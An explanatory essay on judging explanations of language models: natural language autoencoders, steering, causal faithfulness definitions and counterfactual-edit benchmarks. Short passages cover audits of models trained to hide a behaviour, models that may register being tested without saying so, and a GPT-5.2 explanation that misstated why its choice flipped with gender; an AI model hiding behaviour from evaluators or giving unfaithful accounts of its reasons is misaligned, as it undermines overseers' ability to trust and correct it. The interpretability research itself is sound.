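A label has to fit a feature in a fixed dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the dictionary with ordinary English. Their method, which they developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model they want to explain:

1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation vector *h* in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description *z*, usually a few short paragraphs.
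2. The *reconstructor*, which has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, reads *z* and produces a vector ĥ.
3. The verbalizer's reward is −‖*h* − ĥ‖², so it is higher the closer ĥ comes to *h*. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with high rewards more likely, while ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to rebuild *h* from them.

This reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It had been asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries.

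They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, 1 − E‖*h* − ĥ‖² / E‖*h* − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. After the initial training, the autoencoders typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished ones reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These figures measure how much of the activation's variance can be recovered from the text, but a description can recover most of the variance and still omit what affects the output. Suppose a verbalizer for the restaurant network reported only whether a review praised the service. As in the encoding-probe example, that would be enough to recover 82% of the variance, which is above the range for real autoencoders. The description would not mention food, the only thing that affects the network's output.

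Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) found something similar in large models. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, they trained small modules to edit a model's activations so that it would respond as if someone had added a suggestion to its prompt or removed one. In a DeepSeek model, modules trained to match the target activations did so more closely than modules trained to match the outputs directly, but they recovered less of the change in the model's output probabilities (20.4% compared with 47.8%).

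### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a sentence can identify an activation without explaining what it does. They imagine a description that links a state to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The linked words identify the state and may be enough for the reconstructor, while the added claim is about what the state does. If someone deleted that claim, or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the edit moved the reconstructed vector, regardless of whether either claim was true.

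By contrast, researchers tested an explanation in a way that could have refuted it. They replaced a model's internal "Texas" feature with one for California, and the model named Sacramento instead of Austin as the capital.

Several experiments support the objection, at least for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. Dingeto calls this a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the general topic seems to account for most of the score.

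*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes a more drastic test, also on Qwen, in which researchers had Claude write false summaries for the initial training. The resulting autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, although a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. Even for the normal autoencoder, only 7.6% of claims were rated plausible. Some of the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the researchers suspect that such fragments are enough for a decent reconstruction.

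Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and found that removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the trend was noisy. They conclude that the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim. The test covered only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing.

### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

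Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes, treating them as hypotheses and checking them by other means, rather than relying on reconstruction. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions suggested that it represented the users as native Russian speakers. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts, but not the responses, into English.

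Their best-known check is an intervention. Given the first line of a couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", Opus 4.6 ends the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit, which suggests that the model plans the rhyme. The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one vector from the other, and added a scaled copy of the difference to the model's activation at the line break, a technique called *steering*. When the scale was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

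This is causal evidence, which no reconstruction score could have provided. It shows that moving the activation at the line break in this direction changes a rhyme that comes several words later. It gives weaker support to the claim that the model had been using a plan to write "rabbit", for three reasons:

- The push was large. "Rabbit" disappeared only when the added vector was at least half as long as the activation itself, and so strong a push might override whatever the model would normally use.
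- The edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so the vector might simply make "mouse" more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.
- A more precise test failed. When they replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement did consistently produce "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. The failure in Opus may therefore mean that they edited the wrong layer, or that the reconstruction was too rough.

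A second experiment avoids the problem with "mouse". A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the model then usually gave an even number when a user asked for an odd one. Researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but doubt that it must be a belief. A representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, could respond to the steering in the same way.

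Šekrst and Geld also argue that successful steering does not validate the reconstruction score. The word "mouse" moved the reconstructed vector to a different region, and steering then showed what that region does. A word that pointed to the same region but described it wrongly would have scored just as well. Each intervention therefore supports only the claim it tests, so the next description still needs its own intervention.

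Such tests are hardest to design where people most want the descriptions, such as when a model may suspect that it is being tested but its output doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often for evaluation transcripts than for real use, and that making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce these mentions. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the model's internal state only tracked how artificial a prompt looks.

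### Using descriptions to predict what an edit will do

If descriptions and labels reveal why a model does something, they should help people predict which changes to a prompt would stop it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this. Three of its four authors had worked on natural language autoencoders. The team first used an AI agent to find unexpected behaviours and test possible causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

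They then gave another agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these agents could also consult labelled sparse autoencoder features or natural language autoencoder descriptions, but they could not run interventions. Agents with either tool predicted no better than an agent that saw only the transcript. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but a judge model found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

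Both kinds of tool had helped earlier audits of models trained to hide an unusual behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves out-of-place concepts in the activations, which an auditor can spot without knowing what they do. An ordinary behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt that looks no more suspicious than everything else the model encodes. Better tools might still connect the cause to the behaviour, but some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

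## Choosing a standard: faithfulness defined by causal effect

Researchers usually judge an explanation of a model by its *faithfulness*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Few people disagree with this description, but it doesn't define a network's reasoning process or provide a way to compare an explanation with it. Lyu and colleagues found that researchers tend to define faithfulness by whichever test they use, so results from different studies often conflict.

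### Faithful and convincing explanations

Even under the loose description, an explanation can be convincing without being faithful, though people often make the mistake of judging explanations by how convincing they are. Jacovi and Goldberg call a convincing explanation *plausible*. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

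Lyu and colleagues give two extreme cases. A copy of the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could understand it. A list of the features people say they would use themselves would convince those people, but it would contain no information about the model. An odd explanation may also be correct. The explanation that a model judges the tone of reviews by words like "the" and "a" could be wrong, or the model could really be using those words.

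Jacovi and Goldberg advise against asking people to rate explanations for faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also warn against measuring faithfulness by how much an explanation helps people. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at deciding when to trust the model, even though the highlights do not show how the model works.

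### What the loose definition leaves open

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Its main example is a two-part model in which a selector highlights some words of a text and a predictor receives only those words. The highlight therefore looks faithful by construction, but the selector might determine the answer itself and signal it to the predictor, for instance by highlighting the start of the text for one answer and the end for the other.

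To see whether this could happen, they trained a classifier to predict such models' decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one model of film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nothing in the design prevents the predictor from using the positions, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

A selector's highlight could also conceal the reason for its prediction. The selector might classify a film review as negative because the review mentions Iran, and then highlight the word "disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction, but a reader would not know this from the highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore redefine a faithful method as one that accurately describes causal information about the decision. They separately require that readers correctly understand from it what caused the decision.

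Causal information can still mean several things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even though all of them change the input and observe the output. Suppose a model's score for a review is 0.9 if the review contains "superb" or "delicious" (or both), plus 0.1 if it contains "clean". A review with all three words scores 1.0. Two explanations each highlight one word:

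| Highlighted word | Score with only this word | Score without this word |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| "clean" | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A test of *sufficiency* keeps only the highlighted word and ranks an explanation higher if more of the score remains, which favors "superb". A test of *comprehensiveness* deletes the highlighted word and ranks an explanation higher if the score falls further, which favors "clean". Neither test is mistaken, because a highlight could mean either that these words are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general requirement of faithfulness doesn't determine which meaning to use.

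### The causal concept effect

Gat and colleagues argue that causality should be central to the definition of faithfulness. They reason that an explanation should account for why the model made its prediction, and that a method for finding what the model encodes, or what correlates with its output, can identify a concept that had no effect on the prediction.

To make this precise, they compare explanations with the *causal concept effect* (CaCE). Let f be the model, and let C be a concept that someone changes from c to c′. Then

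CaCE_f(C, c, c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where E is an average over the texts X that the world would produce. In words, it is the model's average output if the concept had the value c′ in every text, minus its average output if the concept had the value c in every text.

The individual version (ICaCE) concerns a single text x:

ICaCE_f(x, C, c′) = E[f(X) | x, do(C = c′)] − f(x)

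The first term is the model's expected output if this text had been written with the concept at c′. A claim about one prediction needs this version, because opposite effects on different texts can cancel in the average.

The individual effect depends on what stays the same when the concept changes. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) add a variable ε to the definition for everything else that shaped the text, such as the writer's persona. They replace the first term with E[f(X) | do(C = c′, ℰ = ε)], which keeps this background the same before and after the change. They can compute this exactly because a language model generated their texts from known inputs without random sampling, but nobody knows all of ε for a real text.

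Changing one concept can also change others. Gat and colleagues describe a patient whose cough can cause a sore throat. Making the cough milder may also make the throat less sore, and both changes would appear in the patient's message to a doctor. The *total effect* of the cough on a diagnostic model includes the change that comes through the sore throat, while the *direct effect* holds the sore throat fixed. CaCE measures the total effect, so a model whose output depends only on sore throats would still have a non-zero CaCE for coughing. A researcher needs the direct effect to show that the model itself responds to a concept.

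*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) uses "causal faithfulness" in a narrower sense, to mean that a model's answer depends on the reasoning the model wrote out beforehand. Gat and colleagues' requirement also applies to explanations produced after the prediction.

### Ranking concepts by their effects

Many explanation methods give scores that are not meant to equal causal effects, so Gat and colleagues ask only that the scores put the effects in the right order. Let S(f, C, c, c′) be the score that a method gives to changing C from c to c′, calculated from a dataset D. The data come from a *data-generating process* G, the full set of causes that produces the concepts and the texts. The method is *order-faithful* if, for two changes,

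E[S(f, C₁, c₁, c₁′)] > E[S(f, C₂, c₂, c₂′)] ⟺ CaCE_f(C₁, c₁, c₁′) > CaCE_f(C₂, c₂, c₂′)

where the averages on the left are over datasets drawn from G. The double arrow means "if and only if". The method must score the first change higher whenever its effect is larger, and never otherwise.

Suppose a model scores job applicants by the formula 0.5 × experience + 0.2 × skill, where experience and skill are each 1 or 0. The formula does not use gender. The company recruits through two agencies. One sends mostly experienced men, and the other sends mostly inexperienced women. Half of the applicants are men, and 80% of the men are experienced, compared with 20% of the women. Skill is unrelated to gender or experience.

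On average, experience adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to the men's scores and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 to the women's. Skill adds the same to both, so the men score 0.30 higher. The observed gaps and the causal effects are:

| Change | Observed gap in score | Causal concept effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced to experienced | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unskilled to skilled | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Woman to man | 0.30 | 0 |

A method that ranks concepts by their observed gaps puts gender above skill. Skill has the larger causal effect, so the method is not order-faithful. The confounder is the agency, which influences both the gender and the experience of the applicants it sends. If being a man had instead caused people to gain experience at these rates, changing gender would change experience, and the total effect of gender would be 0.30, although its direct effect would still be 0.

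Order-faithfulness is a weak requirement in some ways. Gat and colleagues present it as necessary for faithfulness but don't claim that it is sufficient. A method could score experience at 7, skill at 6 and gender at 5 and have the order right, but an auditor who saw only those scores might wrongly think that gender mattered. The definition also uses signed effects, so a change that lowers the model's score by 0.4 ranks below one that raises it by 0.1. Finding which concept matters most would require comparing absolute values.

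Taken literally, the definition is also all-or-nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and so fails on some inputs. Toker and colleagues turn order-faithfulness into a score. For each text, each pair of changes and each class the model can predict, they check whether the method orders the two individual effects correctly. The score is the proportion of correct orderings.

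The same idea works for explanations in words. An older test inserted a word into a model's input and, if the answer changed, checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the word. Siegel and colleagues point out that a model could pass by repeating its whole input in the explanation. They instead measure the correlation between how far an inserted word shifts the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. By the older test, Llama 2 70B did better on common-sense questions, where its explanations omitted 24% of the words that changed its answer, than on natural language inference, where they omitted 29%. But the correlation was 0.08 for common-sense questions and 0.41 for natural language inference. The common-sense explanations tended to repeat much of the question, so a mention was weak evidence that a word mattered.

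### The theorem and its proof

An auditor who knew about experience could correct the hiring example by comparing men and women with the same experience, who have the same average score. Gat and colleagues' theorem concerns cases in which the auditor doesn't know what to hold fixed. It has two parts:

- Methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of changes.
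- For any method that uses only observed data, and for every data-generating process, there is a slightly modified process and a model for which the method is not order-faithful.

An *approximate counterfactual* is a text x̃ that stands in for the text that would have existed if the concept had been different. By definition, the model's output on it equals the output on the true counterfactual plus an error that averages zero. The first part then takes three steps:

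1. For each text in the dataset, the method obtains a version with the concept at c′ and a version with it at c. Its score is the average of f(x̃_c′) − f(x̃_c).
2. Because the errors average zero, the expected value of f(x̃_c′) is E[f(X) | do(C = c′)]. The same is true for c.
3. Subtracting one from the other gives the CaCE. The method's expected scores are therefore equal to the causal effects, and so they have the same order.

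The second part concerns what Gat and colleagues call a *non-causal* method. For each example, such a method may make any use of the text, the model's output and the value of the concept it is scoring. If it ranks some pair of concepts incorrectly, there is nothing left to prove. So suppose it correctly ranks experience, with an effect of 0.5, above skill, with an effect of 0.2. The difference, d, is 0.3.

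1. Add a hidden cause of experience. For example, suppose that one agency now sends all the experienced applicants and no others. Let A be 1 for applicants from that agency and 0 for the rest. In the observed data, A always equals experience.
2. Replace the model with f′ = f − 2d × experience + 2d × A. With these numbers, the new score is −0.1 × experience + 0.2 × skill + 0.6 × A.
3. In the observed data, the two added terms always cancel, so every applicant gets the same score as before. The texts, outputs and concept values have the same distribution as before too. The method therefore gives the same expected scores and still ranks experience above skill.
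4. Now intervene. Setting everybody's experience to 1 doesn't change which agency sent them, so the added terms no longer cancel. The effect of experience is −0.1, while the effect of skill is still 0.2.

The correct order has reversed, so the method's unchanged ranking is now wrong. The same construction works for other concepts and numbers. If the larger effect exceeds the smaller one by d, the construction lowers it by 2d, which puts it d below. The chosen concept must have no causes among the other concepts, and at least one such concept always exists because causal graphs have no loops.

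The formula printed in the paper mistakenly attaches the extra terms to the concept's old value, c₁, which raises the effect by 2d and leaves the order unchanged. Attaching them to the new value, c₁′, as in the example, reverses the order, as the proof requires.

### How much the theorem establishes

The first part follows almost immediately from the definition of an approximate counterfactual. The difficulty is finding texts whose errors average zero. Suppose a language model writes a man's version and a woman's version of each applicant's CV, and a common stereotype leads it to give the man's version experience and the woman's version none for half of the applicants. The method would then score gender at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and rank it above skill, which is the same mistake that the observed gaps led to. Collecting more CVs would not help, because this error doesn't average out. A smaller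 bias would do less harm, since the ranking stays correct as long as the errors are smaller than the differences between the effects.

The theorem also doesn't divide methods as neatly as its wording suggests. Gat and colleagues have two methods. One uses a language model to rewrite the text. The other, *matching*, uses an existing text that differs in the target concept but is similar in the known confounders. Matching would also fail in the case of the hidden agency. Every experienced applicant available as a match would come from the same agency, so matching would estimate the effect of experience at 0.5 when the true effect is −0.1. This failure doesn't contradict the theorem, because the matches' errors don't average zero and so the matches don't count as approximate counterfactuals. But a researcher who didn't know about the agency couldn't tell that the theorem's guarantee no longer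 applied.

The second part shows that a non-causal method can fail, but not how often it does. The modification is small in that it adds one variable and two arrows to the causal graph, but it changes the model greatly, since a model that rewarded experience now penalises it. The new model must also have access to the applicant's agency, which the proof simply grants, although the recorded text is the same as before. Gat and colleagues suggest that, in practice, the hidden cause might alter the text on its way to the model. For example, an agency might attach a cover sheet that the auditor's copies lack. An auditor who has the model's complete input is safe from this construction, but not from ordinary confounding like that between gender and experience.

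How often correlational rankings are wrong therefore depends on the data. In the hiring example, the observed gap for gender is 0.5 times the difference between the shares of men and women with experience. It exceeds the gap for skill only if that difference is more than 40 percentage points. Below that, the ranking is correct, but gender still gets a positive score when it should get zero.

### Explanations that help predict the model

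Other researchers judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use this standard to assess the explanations that language models give of their own answers. Their test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset, which usually differs in one or two features.
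3. A second model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the guesses were right.

They call their measure *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the NSG is 6/20, which means the explanations removed 30% of its errors. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, using five predictors. Every model's explanations helped on average, with an NSG between 11% and 37%.

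This standard has the advantage of not requiring a causal graph or a list of concepts, and it can test explanations in ordinary language. It also covers interactions between concepts. Mayne and colleagues think that testing one concept at a time misses these. Suppose a company's model accepts only applicants who have both experience and skill. For someone with neither, changing either one alone has no effect. "You needed both" would still be a good explanation, and it would help a predictor when both change.

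The test is also partly causal. The model's only input is the description of a case, so if changing one feature changes the answer, that feature matters. But an explanation can improve predictions without giving the real reason. Suppose the hiring model's explanation were "I prefer men". This would help on pairs in which the man is experienced and the woman is not, but mislead on pairs that differ only in gender, so its NSG would depend on the mix of pairs. Mayne and colleagues choose real cases to keep the test realistic, so features that go together in the data will often change together in the test.

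A control experiment suggests that much of the gain comes from general plausibility. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the borrowed explanations still achieved about nine tenths of the gain. For example, the NSG for GPT-5 models was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. An outside model with only the question and the answer could therefore supply most of what helped the predictors.

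Averages can also hide serious failures. About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, saying it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Directly testing the effect of gender would have shown that the explanation was unfaithful.

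### Explanations that match the model's steps

Causal effects on the output are weak evidence of how the model produces it. In their survey, Jacovi and Goldberg found that some faithfulness tests rely on the unstated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption because two sorting algorithms can put every list in the same order by quite different steps, and it would be strange to require the same explanation for both.

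Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a standard that does distinguish them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithms inside a network. They say an explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has *explanatory* faithfulness to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer match the model's own over some distribution of inputs. Such an explanation must be detailed enough to run, at least in principle, like a program.

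This standard is more demanding than order-faithfulness. Suppose one hiring model adds 0.5 for experience, while another adds 0.7 at one layer and subtracts 0.2 at a later one. Every concept has the same effect on the final score in both models, so the same ranking is order-faithful for both. An engineer who wants to edit the later layer needs to know which of the two models they have, but an applicant who wants to know why they were rejected probably does not.

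The definition has a gap if "closely match" means only a small distance between activations. In the restaurant network, the output copies *a* (food) and ignores *b* (service). An explanation that predicted *b* correctly and *a* wrongly could match the activations as closely as one that predicted *a* correctly and *b* wrongly, but only the latter would describe what determines the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly address this by also requiring explanations in mechanistic interpretability to trace a continuous causal chain from input to output. Establishing such a chain requires interventions on the steps themselves, which a framework called causal abstraction provides, because matching activations on observed inputs is not enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that how close a match has to be depends on what the explanation is for.

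### Which comparison to make

Shanklin and colleagues think that the purpose of an explanation should decide the standard. If the purpose is to show that a model predicted something because of a given feature, the explanation should be judged by causal effects, and sometimes the law supports this standard too. US lenders that refuse someone credit must state their "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of this rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", so a reason that only correlates with the score would not qualify.

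Even then, the lender has to decide whom to compare the applicant with. The official interpretation gives two acceptable methods. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average of all applicants instead.

The two methods can give different reasons when applied to the hiring formula. Suppose that the passing score is 0.2 and that a rejected applicant has neither experience nor skill. The people who scored exactly 0.2 all have skill and no experience, so comparing the applicant with them gives lack of skill as the reason. Half of all applicants have experience, and suppose that half have skill. The rejected applicant is then 0.25 below the average on experience and 0.10 below it on skill, so comparing the applicant with the average gives lack of experience as the main reason.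 Both reasons are correct about what the model does, and neither involves gender.

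## Changing the input to measure a concept's effect

The most direct way to estimate a causal concept effect is to change the concept in the text and see whether the model's output changes. This doesn't require access to the activations, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can only send text to.

Gat and colleagues illustrate the method with a short restaurant review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." To find out how service affects a model that rates reviews, a researcher would take these steps:

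1. Draw a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Here, arrows run from food, service, ambiance and noise to the review.
2. Use the graph to decide what the edit must leave alone, which in this case is the food, the ambiance and the noise.
3. Write the edited review, or have a language model write it: "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter."
4. Run the model on both reviews and subtract the first output from the second.
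5. Do the same for many reviews and average the differences.

Step 4 estimates the effect on one prediction, and step 5 estimates the average effect. The average also includes reviews that already praise the service. For these, the researcher edits the review in the other direction and subtracts the output for the edited review from the output for the original.

With matching, the researcher looks for an existing review instead of writing one. For the review with the rude waiter, Gat and colleagues give the match "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." The match mentions pizza instead of lobster, but it still praises the food and the ambiance, and it praises the service instead of criticizing it. Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating text.

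### What to hold fixed

Holding the wrong things fixed can produce a large effect where there is none. Take the restaurant network and its 100 reviews, where food and service agree 90 times, and suppose that each diner also gave one star for good food and one for good service. A researcher who compares reviews with good and poor service could get three different answers:

| Reviews compared | Average output, good service | Average output, poor service | Difference |
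|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Only those with good food | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only those with one star | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The network ignores service, so the true effect is 0, and only the second comparison gives that result. The first is wrong because the restaurant's management is a confounder. We can't hold management fixed in a review, but holding the food fixed blocks the path through which management links service to the output. The general rule, Pearl's *back-door criterion*, is to hold fixed a set of variables that blocks every path between the concept and the output that has an arrow into the concept. The set must not include anything the concept affects.

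The third comparison breaks this rule because service affects the star rating. The rating is a *collider*, a variable affected by two others, in this case food and service. If a one-star review praises the service, the food must have been bad, so holding the rating fixed creates a link between service and food. The same thing can happen with edited text. An editor told to make the waiter friendly and keep the diner's rating the same would have to describe the lobster as worse.

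A *mediator* is a variable through which the concept affects the output, and whether to hold it fixed depends on the question. In the hiring example, if gender affected experience, gender's direct effect on the score would be 0 and its total effect 0.30. To measure the direct effect, a researcher would change the gender on women's CVs to male and leave their experience unchanged. To measure the total effect, the researcher would also add experience for the women who lack it but would have gained it as men. Since 20% of the women and 80% of the men have experience, that is three quarters of the women who lack it. Adding experience for all of them would give 0.40 instead of 0.30.

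The total effect is the one to measure when the question is whether an applicant would have scored higher had she been a man.

Edits for the direct effect are easier for language models to make. Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to weaken the cough in a patient's message, in an example where a cough can cause a sore throat. When they told it to keep the sore throat fixed, it changed only the cough. When they told it that the cough could affect the sore throat, it sometimes made the sore throat milder and sometimes left it much the same. Both outcomes are possible, but the estimated average effect is right only if each appears in the edited messages as often as it would in real patients. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may not get these proportions right.

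### Testing the estimates against human edits

To check such estimates, researchers need a reference text that stands in for the true counterfactual. In 2022, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built a set of these called CEBaB. They asked people to rewrite restaurant reviews from OpenTable so that a single concept changed in each, for example from good service to bad. The four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) each have three possible values, which makes 24 changes from one value to another.

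Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to explain five models that predict a review's star rating: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama 2. Each model outputs five probabilities, one for each rating, so an effect is a list of five differences. The error of a method is the distance between its estimate and the effect of the human edit, averaged over three ways of measuring distance:

| Method | Error, one text | Error, average of ten texts |
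|---|---|---|
| Edits by T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Edits by ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Edits by ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with Gat and colleagues' model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random matching | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Propensity matching | 0.70 | 0.57 |

The generated edits were clearly the most accurate. The best matching method was a model that Gat and colleagues trained to place a review close to generated edits of it and far from reviews in which the wrong concept had changed. The pool of reviews it could choose from limited its accuracy. When the researchers added the human edits to the pool, its error fell to 0.09. Averaging over ten texts improved every method, and ten random matches were nearly as good as one match from the trained model.

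Propensity matching did worse than picking reviews at random, even though it is a standard technique in causal inference. It estimates how likely each text is to have the target value of the concept, then pairs texts with similar estimates. It probably failed because a review usually makes it obvious whether the waiter was rude, so the estimates are close to 0 or 1 and contain little information about the food. The friendly-waiter reviews whose estimates are closest to that of a rude-waiter review are the ones the classifier misclassified, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble it in other ways.

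### Texts from a known causal model

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB mainly tests how well a language model imitates a human editor. Both make the smallest change that will do, so their texts agree, but the text that the world would have produced might be different. In LIBERTy, which came out in January 2026, they avoid this problem by specifying the process that produces the texts:

1. They write an equation for each concept, which gives its value from its causes plus random noise.
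2. They draw the noise, calculate the concepts, and pick a persona and a template for the text.
3. GPT-4o writes the text from these, with random sampling turned off.
4. To produce the counterfactual, they change one concept, keep the noise, persona and template, recalculate everything that depends on the concept, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

For instance, one dataset codes nurses' ages and their years in the job as 0, 1 or 2. The equation for years in the job is 0.8 × age + noise, rounded to the nearest of these values. A nurse in the middle age group whose noise is 0.1 gets 0.9, which rounds to 1, or 10–19 years. Moving her to the oldest group while keeping the same noise gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, or 20–25 years. In her counterfactual interview, she is therefore older and has a longer career.

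That dataset contains interviews between nurses and a human resources department, and the model predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. In the second dataset, patients describe symptoms as they would on a medical forum, and the model chooses between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. In the third, the model rates job applicants from their personal statements. The texts average more than 300 words, much longer than CEBaB's reviews.

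Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They trained three of them on the task (DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model) and only prompted the other two (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o). The averages across models and datasets were:

| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a network trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
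| Matching on general similarity of the text | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Generated edits | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE, which edits activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Generated edits, the best method on CEBaB, were now worse than every kind of matching. The edits' order-faithfulness was about what random ordering would achieve if few effects were tied. Toker and colleagues attribute this to the fact that matches come from the same process as the original texts. If older nurses in the data have longer careers, the matches for an older nurse will too. The language model that writes the edits was never given these data, so its choice of what else to change is a guess.

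This is a fair criticism of using generated edits to estimate total effects, but the comparison also favoured matching because GPT-4o wrote all the candidate matches and the counterfactuals, while Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the edits. Some of the error may therefore come from differences in style between the two models.

It is also unclear how far the best matching method would generalise. It finds matches with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the outcome. Toker and colleagues suggest that such a network groups texts in a way that suits the task. But when Gat and colleagues tried a matcher trained to predict star ratings, its error was 0.66, the same as random matching. In LIBERTy, the method's error was 0.16 when the explained model was also a DeBERTa trained on the task, and 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. Part of the method's lead may therefore come from its resemblance to some of the models it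 explained.

Telling the editor about the causal graph helped less than one might expect. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job applications. The prompt that named the mediators and confounders had an error of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.54. A prompt that listed all the concepts without their roles, and mentioned that some might need adjusting, did better on both measures, with scores of 0.54 and 0.58. Toker and colleagues nevertheless write that the prompt naming the mediators and confounders was the best.

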